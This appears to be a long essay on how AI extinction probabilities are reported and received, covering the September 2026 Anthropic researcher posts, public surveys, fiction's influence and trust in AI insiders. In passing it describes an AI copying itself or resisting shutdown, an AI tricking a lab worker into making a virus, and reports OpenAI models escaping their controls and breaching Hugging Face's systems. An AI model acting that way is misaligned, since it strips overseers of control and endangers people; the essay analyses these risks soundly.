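People who expect a p(doom) to be a measurement of AI, rather than a statement of one person's belief, may conclude that it is worthless. Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, a Spanish article about the Anthropic researcher's 10 percent, argued that the figure means nothing and could just as well be 90 percent or zero. This goes too far, because the figure does show what one informed person believes, and someone who believed 90 percent would probably make different choices. A political scientist's newsletter, Hegemon's *We’re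 all going to die?*, accepts such percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence and not lottery odds.

Other listeners hear a probability as an alarm. They want to know what has gone wrong and who is dealing with it, and they may react the same way to 5 percent as to 20. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took the researchers' statements as an admission that they were building something they believed could kill everyone, and that they did not intend to stop. He doubts that the AI agents in question could become superintelligent, but he is angry about what the researchers say they are doing, so a more careful estimate wouldn't address his anger.

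Exchanging personal percentages can also make outsiders take the subject less seriously. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared this to a late-night dorm conversation, with each person announcing a number ("I'm an under 10% guy").

### The posts of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post, which didn't give a probability, had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Fortune (2026).

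The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science and still works there. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, then described what AI developers believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three:

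| Researcher | Outcome | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | The next few years | None given |

Both Coxon and Hubinger said today's AI was not what they feared. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction."

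Hubinger's post is ambiguous because "it" could refer to AI killing everyone or to AI becoming able to kill everyone. A 10 percent chance of the second would be a weaker claim. Most people took the post the first way, which is the more natural reading, but Tom's Hardware kept the ambiguity in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

### How the claim changed in the news

The posts were short and public, but several news outlets combined or altered them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) paired Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed the result to a "whistleblower". The columnist asked, half in jest, whether there was any point in paying into a pension, though a 10 percent chance of everyone dying by 2030 would still leave an almost 90 percent chance of needing one.

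The news agency report in the Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) correctly attributed the estimate to Hubinger, but the summary above it attributed the estimate to Anthropic. The summary's wording makes a personal opinion look like a company finding, with a team and a method behind it.

Axios introduced the three posts as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's time span runs until 2036. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* made the opposite mistake and stated a longer time span than Coxon had. Xataka's headline dropped the words "more than", and L'Express attributed the 10 percent to Coxon.

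Other coverage was more careful. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explained, though not in its headline, that Hubinger was giving a personal view, that Anthropic had not officially adopted the number, and that the danger he described came from future systems.

### Time span, outcome and condition

Changing a date can change the claim a great deal. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call the annual risk r. The chance of getting through ten years without extinction is then (1 − r)^10, so a 10 percent risk over ten years means:

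1 − (1 − r)^10 = 0.10

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

This is about 1 percent a year. At that rate, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4 percent. The Irish Times' version, 10 percent by 2030, implies about 2.4 percent a year, more than double the original. An estimate of 10 percent over the next hundred years implies only about 0.1 percent a year. A p(doom) of 10 percent with no date could mean any of these.

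Assuming constant risk makes the figures easier to compare, but it doesn't fit what Hubinger said. If present models pose little risk and later ones pose much more, the annual figure should start low and rise. For example, if the annual risk were zero for five years, it would have to be about 2.1 percent in each of the next five to reach 10 percent overall, and a safe 2027 would not be evidence that he was wrong.

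The outcome a probability refers to can also change without anyone noticing. In September, Axios listed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction next to a 25 percent estimate from Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Hegemon described the September debate as a bidding war over the odds, but the estimates weren't all for the same outcome.

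The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the Irish Times that the estimates vary so much because forecasters are "clueless". In one of the newspaper's examples, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another, 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 2.1 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. If the risk is constant over time, the first figure comes to about 15 percent by 2100, so the different dates account for about half of the ratio between the two estimates. The nine forecasters' estimate is still about seven times as high, even though it is for a worse outcome, so the two groups disagree about the risk itself.

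Headlines also tend to leave out the conditions. For Hubinger's fear to come true, developers would first have to build superintelligence. Ignoring other routes to extinction, his estimate has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction | superintelligence)

Two people can give the same p(doom) and disagree about both how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be. In an invented example, both put the overall risk at 10 percent. If one of them sees a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, that person must think it would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If the other sees only a 20 percent chance of it arriving in that time, they must think it would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

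Forecasters may also make different assumptions about what governments will do. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania asks what a non-expert should make of estimates that range from 0.1 to 100 percent. One of his readers points out that some forecasters who give low estimates probably assume that governments will restrict or ban the technology. It would be a mistake to use those estimates to argue against restrictions.

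### Laboratory shorthand and airline passengers

According to Axios, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outside the lab, almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

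The comparison is fair to Hubinger in one respect, because it places the danger in the next generation of planes, not the one at the gate. Passengers might still refuse to board. They would certainly ask why the company was building the new plane, and it wouldn't help to tell them that "one in ten" was only a personal judgement. People expect an aircraft maker to show that a plane is safe before selling it, so the laboratory's explanation that the number stands for deep uncertainty would worry the passengers more.

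People can therefore treat Hubinger's post as an alarm without misunderstanding it. He wrote that his employer had no plan for the problem, which would be alarming even without a number. They do misunderstand him if they think someone has measured the 10 percent, or that it applies to the chatbot on their phone.

The comparison is misleading about how much evidence supports each estimate. Boeing's engineers could base theirs on test results and decades of crash investigations, so "one in ten" from them would be close to a measurement. Hinton, by contrast, told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

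### Whether to give a number at all

The best argument for giving numbers is that they reveal disagreements that shared wording hides. Kent's colleagues had signed the same sentence and discovered that they disagreed only when he asked for odds. Similarly, someone who puts the chance at one in a million and someone who puts it at nine in ten could both sign the statement "AI could kill everyone." Readers can tell that the Irish Times moved a deadline only because Hubinger gave a number and a time span. People can also use numbers to spot inconsistent thinking, as when the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a higher median probability for a narrower outcome than for a broader one.

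Harford adds that if forecasters name a measurable outcome and a deadline, other people can later check whether they were right, an advantage the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has promoted for years. Harford notes that waiting to see isn't a satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die. Tetlock now works on a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The project's forecasts put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, but a forecaster who does well on those could still be wrong about extinction.

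The argument against giving numbers is that they make a guess look like a calculation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished their 2024 essay that autumn as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new preface in which they write that p(doom) hides vague intuitions behind "a facade of quantification". Most percentages people see come from a tested method, they argue, so people give the same trust to one that doesn't. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They think numbers are generally good in forecasting, and they don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead. The newsletter Big Technology also complains that the percentages given by employees of AI laboratories make guesswork seem mathematical.

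This objection is strongest against a single figure given without reasons, like the one in Hubinger's post. It is a weaker argument for going back to words. A researcher who deletes ">10%" and keeps "could kill all humans" hasn't made the claim more accurate, and listeners will supply their own numbers, as Wark's analysts did.

A wide range would express the uncertainty better than a single figure, and there is some evidence that readers notice the difference. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges beside the words, readers' own ranges became narrower too. An analyst could use a range and also follow the directive's rule about confidence, writing that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2036 is between 1 and 30 percent, with nearly all of it coming from systems nobody has built yet. The analyst would then explain in a separate sentence that they have little confidence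 in the estimate because there are no past cases, though many headlines would probably include only the 30 percent.

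## Why the scenarios are heard as science fiction

Some listeners understand the scenario and the number but still say it sounds like a film. People who work on existential risk have blamed this on Hollywood or human psychology. But when researchers asked people why they rejected the warning, very few mentioned science fiction. They more often wrote that other dangers were more urgent, that AI wouldn't cause extinction, or that it was too early to worry.

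### The reasons people give

In 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement on extinction, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes Rethink Priorities' follow-up with 1,101 new participants, all US adults from an online panel. Of these, 342 disagreed, and two researchers sorted their written explanations into themes. An explanation could fit several themes.

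| Theme | Share of the 342 | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Nuclear war, pandemics or climate change matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Today's AI is too weak, or the danger is decades away |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can regulate it or switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
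| Not capable | 5% | AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The idea comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The percentages are a rough guide to which objections come up most. The 2.9 percent who mentioned science fiction were about ten of the 342 people. More may have been thinking of films without saying so, and the researchers counted only what people wrote. People also don't always know why they believe something, so they may have thought of their stated reason afterwards. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight the sample to match the population.

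The most common objection, that other priorities matter more, was partly a response to the wording of the sentence, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people rejected the comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone who thinks that may still support measures to make AI safer. Among participants younger than the median age, 43.3 percent named other priorities, compared with 27.8 percent of the older ones. Many of them had climate change in mind.

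Those who answered "not yet" often seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it yet. This follows only if AI will improve slowly, or if governments could react in time. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) survey and reject sceptical arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They reply that safety measures may take longer to develop than superintelligence, and compare waiting for clear danger to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

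One participant had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that everyone was still here 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe text messages reliably. That was a fair observation about the AI this person knew in 2023, but it would be a poor guide to the AI of 2026.

Some objections about control are mistaken. One participant argued that companies can clearly control exactly what AI does, because they have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Another reasonably asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer running a dangerous AI system. AI safety researchers answer that a capable system might copy itself elsewhere or resist, but people who have never heard that answer have no reason to assume it exists.

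### Similar objections from people who know the field

People who have thought about AI for years raise more developed versions of the same objections. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and 2026. The study used language models to break each argument into premises, and sorted these into present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements. It then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for where each pair conflicted. Most of the paired guests had never debated each other.

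Koçak and colleagues separated root disagreements from those that follow from another disagreement. Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40.1 percent concerned cause and effect, 25.7 percent forecasts, 19 percent present facts, and 11.1 percent values. Facts made up 38.6 percent of the premises in these arguments, but the guests seldom disagreed about them.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote *AI Risk Skepticism*, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and many good AI systems to contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that eventually modify themselves, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. More information about current chatbots wouldn't settle their disagreement about future systems.

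Ten guests argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a stronger version of "not yet". Others argued that because people design AI, it won't have the drives evolution gave living things, which is a more careful version of the objection about control. So a survey participant who gives one of these reasons isn't necessarily confused or thinking of a film. But the podcast's guests don't represent experts in general, and language models did the sorting. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the comparisons.

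### Psychological explanations

*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, claims that most people first respond with "ridicule, denial and disbelief". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 59 percent who agreed with the Center's sentence. PauseAI lists many explanations for the disbelief, but most come from research on other hazards, and it doesn't test them on AI.

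People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so the habit should make extinction from any cause seem unlikely. It may also help explain why people in YouGov's 2025 survey picked nuclear war and pandemics, which have precedents, more often than AI as likely causes of extinction. But the same ranking could be reasonable, because precedents are also evidence of risk.

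Films could have the opposite effect, because people can remember an invented example as easily as a real one. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* makes this argument about electronic devices people put under their skin. Viewers who keep seeing implanted microchips used for tracking recall the image more easily, even if they would never cite a film as a reason for their beliefs. If the same happens with AI, films about killer machines should make the danger seem more likely.

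Research on dread also predicts more fear of extinction through AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people see a hazard as riskier when they dread it, for instance because it is catastrophic, involuntary and hard to control. The other main feature that distinguished hazards was unfamiliarity, which includes being new, invisible or poorly understood. Extinction through AI has nearly all of these features. Slovic's work therefore can't explain why some people dismiss the danger, but it fits the polls in which most people say they are concerned.

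*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applied Slovic's approach to AI, comparing experts with the public. In this kind of research, people tend to see a technology as safer if they also see it as useful. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day may therefore find it hard to think of AI as deadly, although the chatbot's usefulness is little evidence of how safe a much more capable system would be. PauseAI instead argues that people are calm because AI triggers none of the fears evolution gave them, such as the fear of heights or of large animals with sharp teeth. But many people fear nuclear power, which doesn't trigger those fears either.

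Another explanation is that people struggle to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. Extinction would kill 80 times as many people as a disaster with 100 million deaths, but hardly anyone feels 80 times as bad about it. In one experiment, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as others offered to save 200,000. Critch and Krueger quote the security analyst Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that people may be bad at grasping the significance of very large numbers and very small probabilities. Insensitivity to scale could explain why a listener accepts an analyst's probability but doesn't see why it calls for action, since the expected-loss argument depends on the size of the loss. It can't explain why someone finds the scenario unbelievable, because it only affects how bad an event seems.

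People also tend to underestimate growth that compounds. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. Someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 in the first year, and expects it to keep adding 1 a year, would predict 11. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention in passing that exponential growth is hard to imagine, but they don't test whether this is why people doubt fast progress in AI. A person could understand compound growth and still doubt that AI will keep growing that way, or that more capable AI will be more dangerous.

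PauseAI also suggests that people push the idea away because they don't like thinking about their own deaths. Its closest evidence about AI is an interview in which Yoshua Bengio said he hadn't wanted to think too much about the danger. But Bengio was describing how hard it is to accept that decades of his own work might be harmful, which is different from a fear of dying. The explanation is also hard to refute, because an advocate can claim that any calm listener is in denial. Even if it were true, people who dislike thinking about death might also have good reasons to reject the warning.

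Fatigue is easier to document, at least in individual cases. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an article in The American Conservative, describes how its writer hid under a school desk in nuclear drills, heard in the 1980s that a nuclear winter would starve the survivors, and later heard similar warnings about climate change. This left the writer "a little skeptical" about AI, but not dismissive. The article concludes that earlier failures don't justify ignoring the new warning, and that worried scientists must be much more specific about the danger.

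Those earlier warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a warning about a risk isn't a prediction that the disaster will happen. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year for 40 years, the chance of avoiding it throughout would still have been about 67 percent:

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

The record is also biased, as in the collider case, because nobody would be left to recall a correct prediction of human extinction. But when a confident prediction with a date fails, people do have good reason to trust the same forecaster, or the same kind of argument, a little less next time. Critch and Krueger worry about this "cry wolf" effect, in which unreasonable alarms make people stop listening to reasonable ones.

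### What films and novels do

In CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), worried that sensational science stories and Hollywood films about the end of the world would make it hard to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen. He thought that some imagined scenarios might really be science fiction, while others might be "disquietingly real". He and his colleagues set up the centre partly to tell the two apart, as he explained in *Watching the doomsday clock together*.

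In 2020 Critch and Krueger quoted Rees in their research agenda, ARCHES. They listed association with science fiction as one of four things that could damage discussion of existential risk from AI, along with false alarms, party politics and secrecy about dangerous information. They also thought that sensational media reports had deterred some academics from the subject. But they were repeating Rees's worry and had no new evidence that films make people less willing to believe a serious warning.

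Most people have seen AI in films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19 percent of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. In another survey, 58 percent got information about AI from films, television and social media. Journalists strengthened the association between AI and science fiction. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

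Studies of whether fiction changes opinions have found links in both directions. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a national survey and found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. This doesn't show that watching science fiction caused the support, since people who already like technology may choose to watch more of it.

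Researchers reported in Good Authority, a political science website, that their survey experiment on "killer robots" found the opposite link, but only in a small group of people deeply immersed in fiction. Few participants named science fiction as a reason for their fear, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter also found that public support for a campaign to ban such weapons was the same whether she called them "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". A weapon that chooses its own targets is much easier to picture than a superintelligence, so fiction may matter more where people have less else to base their views on.

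Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how people use fiction by interviewing 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Half were interviewed before the release of ChatGPT and half after. The students described a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected to happen. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

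Most of the students thought science fiction contained some truth, greatly exaggerated, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Six called it entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. A few disliked the gloom of science fiction films so much that they became more positive about AI. In the later interviews, students drew more on their own experience of AI. Some thought chatbots made the films more believable, while others thought chatbots showed how much the films exaggerated.

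Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns resemble film plots. Rees feared something similar, but Vicsek and Pinter didn't test this interpretation, and sixty students in one city can't represent the public. The interviews do show a less obvious way for fiction to matter. A student who puts the danger two centuries away accepts that it is possible but has a reason to do nothing about it now, much like the Americans who answered "not yet".

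Fiction can also lead people to reject an argument that nobody made. In the scenario Nate Soares described, extinction is a side effect and requires no hatred or other emotion. PauseAI points out that machines in films, by contrast, often have human motives, and that the hero usually outwits them. Someone who imagines these machines can reasonably object that computers don't hate anyone. Several participants in Rethink Priorities' survey made a similar argument, writing that AI has no emotions and so no reason to take over.

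### The dilemma of detail

Analysts who don't want their warnings to sound like science fiction have to decide how much detail to give. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, which is what sceptics most want to know. One of Rethink Priorities' participants couldn't see how AI could do it without a physical body, and The American Conservative asked scientists for specifics. But a specific scenario sounds more like a film plot, and each added detail makes it less likely that events will match the scenario.

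This follows from a basic rule of probability. If A is an event and B is a detail about how it happens, then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

P(B|A), the probability of the detail if the event happens, can't be more than 1, so adding the detail can never raise the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of extinction through AI at 2 percent. The analyst thinks that a quarter of this risk comes from engineered viruses. In 40 percent of those cases, an AI system would trick a laboratory worker into making the virus, and half of those cases would happen before 2040. The chance of the whole story is:

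0.02 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.001

The detailed story has a 0.1 percent chance of coming true, one-twentieth the chance of extinction through AI by any route. The analyst meant it as an example, but the listener took it as the whole claim. A listener who says "that will never happen" is almost certainly right about the story, but not necessarily about the overall danger.

Other listeners may believe the detailed version too readily. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although requiring an invasion as well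 could not make the outcome more likely. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe. The experiment did not concern AI, but a well-told AI scenario could mislead people in the same way.

Analysts can reduce both problems by describing several routes, presenting each as an example, and giving one probability for all of them together. They then have to lower that probability when somebody refutes a route. If biologists showed that engineered viruses couldn't cause extinction, for example, an analyst's estimate of 2 percent should fall to about 1.5 percent. If the estimate never falls, however many routes are refuted, the analyst wasn't basing it on those routes.

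### Whether resemblance to fiction is a reason for doubt

H. G. Wells published a novel about a time machine in 1895 and one about atomic bombs in 1914. Engineers later built the bombs, and nobody has built a time machine. A reader in 1914 who knew only that both had appeared in novels couldn't have worked out which was possible.

Resemblance to fiction counts against a claim only if false claims resemble fiction more often than true ones do. Let H be the claim that a danger is real, and F the fact that it resembles a story. Then the odds that the danger is real, once someone notices the resemblance, are:

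P(H|F) / P(not H|F) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(F|H) / P(F|not H)]

If storytellers are as likely to use real dangers as imaginary ones, the last fraction is 1 and the resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against a scenario. Writers invent many impossible disasters because they are exciting, but they also write about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, which governments prepare for. A danger that could kill everyone is likely to attract novelists whether or not it is real. The fraction could therefore be above or below 1, and a listener who treats the resemblance as a refutation assumes the fraction is close to zero.

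"That's science fiction" can still be shorthand for a good objection. Anyone can invent a disaster, most invented disasters will never happen, and nobody has time to investigate them all. If the only reason to believe in extinction through AI were that people can picture it, listeners could reasonably set it aside without proving it impossible. Even under Huw Price's principle that a grave enough danger deserves attention even when it is improbable, people need some reason to take the danger seriously, because otherwise the principle would apply equally to every invented disaster.

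The case for AI risk includes real evidence, but that evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The racing program did pursue the wrong goal, and RAND's researchers couldn't rule out extinction on physical grounds. But the claim that an AI system could take control of the world and keep it still depends mostly on argument. A listener can accept the evidence for the early steps and reasonably call the later ones speculation, as some specialists do. Almost all the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought superintelligence was more suited to fiction than to reality.

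It helps to ask people who call a scenario science fiction which part they mean. Someone who thinks nobody can build superintelligence disagrees with the analyst about technology, and further progress in AI, or the lack of it, is evidence on that question. If the objection is that machines don't hate people, there may be no disagreement, because the analyst's scenario may not require them to.

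## Who is believed: motives, track records and rival camps

Most people cannot check for themselves whether a future AI system could kill everyone, so they judge whether the person who says it could knows the subject and would tell the truth about it. This is difficult with AI because many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that sell them.

### Distrust of AI companies

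In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of US adults, 3 percent trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, 21 percent trusted them some, 29 percent "not so much" and 45 percent not at all. In the same sample, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, even though distrust might be expected to make people doubt what the leaders say about danger. Since 74 percent had little or no trust, at least 47 percent must have been both distrustful and concerned (74 + 73 − 100).

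People can distrust the leaders for opposite reasons. Some may think executives exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, while others may believe in the danger and think executives are too reckless to handle it. The poll doesn't distinguish between these groups, and it didn't cover academics or former employees, whom the public may trust more.

Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 extinction statement voluntarily and now appear baffled when people believe them.

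### The charge that the warnings are marketing

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, November 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He says Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the warnings fit this myth because only a work of genius could be so dangerous. Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims of September 2026 came from. He says most assumed that the people who make a technology must know best.

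Ball thinks the companies have promoted the myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it, and he doesn't claim that the researchers are lying. Others are blunter. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", or exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is.

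Critics have suggested other ways a company could gain. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who called the scenarios "sci-fi", told Gulf News that they help laboratories recruit certain types of people. Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*, a Bosnian article, describes a worry that apocalyptic talk could lead to regulation that favors particular companies. A large company can afford safety tests that would bankrupt a small rival, and a slowdown that applies to every company protects the one in the lead.

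One reply is that the concern is older than the companies. I. J. Good wrote about self-improving machines in 1965, half a century before the founding of OpenAI, and Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This history shows that the industry didn't invent the idea, but the industry could still exploit it.

Another reply is that warnings cost AI companies money, because they invite pauses and regulation. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes a Reuters report that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits by slowing the release of new models. The Reuters report also says the companies want either less regulation or a part in writing it. A company that warns of extinction while seeking lighter rules looks insincere, though its safety staff and lobbyists may want different things.

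Some technology executives play down the dangers of AI, which they probably wouldn't do if talk of extinction were simply good for business. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for advanced AI, told CBS News that there was a "0 percent chance" of AI ending humanity by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a manifesto in August 2026 arguing that concerns about AI are overstated, according to Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*. These executives also have a financial interest, since fear of AI could reduce demand for what they sell, so someone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its motives should discount Nvidia's reassurance too.

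There is little evidence that the warnings bring in money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that discussion of existential risk caused this growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and the faster progress they funded made more people worry.

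### How much a motive matters

A speaker's motive affects how far a warning should change a listener's mind. As with a scenario's resemblance to fiction, a warning counts as evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener initially thinks a danger has a 2 percent chance of being real. A company would have an 80 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger were real, and a 60 percent chance if it weren't, because warnings are good publicity. Its warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 2.6 percent. A researcher who has to resign to speak out might have the same 80 percent chance of warning about a real danger, but only a 10 percent chance of warning about an imaginary one, so the researcher's warning should raise the estimate from 2 percent to about 14 percent.

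If a company would issue the warning just as readily whether or not the danger was real, the warning is worthless as evidence, and the listener should stay at 2 percent, not go lower. People who conclude that AI is safe because its makers profit from fear are inferring more than the motive supports. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue similarly in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* that the leaders calling for a slowdown may be serving themselves but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

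Some people have given up money to speak freely. NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because accepting it meant signing an agreement not to criticise the company. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong about AI.

### Track records and credentials

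Jones argues that the industry has cried wolf too often. In 2004 Bill Gates said spam would disappear within two years, and about 15 years ago Elon Musk said a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These were hopeful promises about products, and most of the researchers who warned about AI in September 2026 had nothing to do with them. These failed predictions are a reason to doubt technology executives who say something will arrive soon, so they count against the short deadlines in some AI warnings more than against the danger itself.

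Jones also writes that fears of losing control haven't come true, but they have on a small scale. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's models got past their controls in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed breaches of their own.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic began the September debate, had little public record to judge. Ball calls him a junior researcher, and Tenbarge cites a report that he had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. His first post, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse*, mentions three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Both descriptions may be accurate, but his own makes him sound less like a newcomer and more like someone with inside knowledge.

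Staff who agreed with Coxon but kept their jobs drew suspicion for staying. Zeteo listed their posts with a sarcastic comment under each. It asked whether one Anthropic employee and his colleagues would give up their equity once the company went public, and pointed out that another man's employer, OpenAI, spends millions lobbying against stricter regulation. These are fair points, but they leave employees no way to be believed, because critics also say that those who leave early don't know enough.

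### Insiders who disagree

People who can't assess the argument may look for agreement among those who can. After Coxon's posts, the BBC spoke to several sceptics who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. According to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, some of them answered the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

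Fraser's objection applies to people who think extinction is inevitable. It doesn't refute Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, which leaves a large chance that extinction won't happen.

Not all the jokes AI staff made about AI killing everyone came from disbelief. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company in 2026, said people joked partly because they had discussed the idea for years and it was so familiar. To an outsider, these jokes sound the same as jokes that dismiss the idea.

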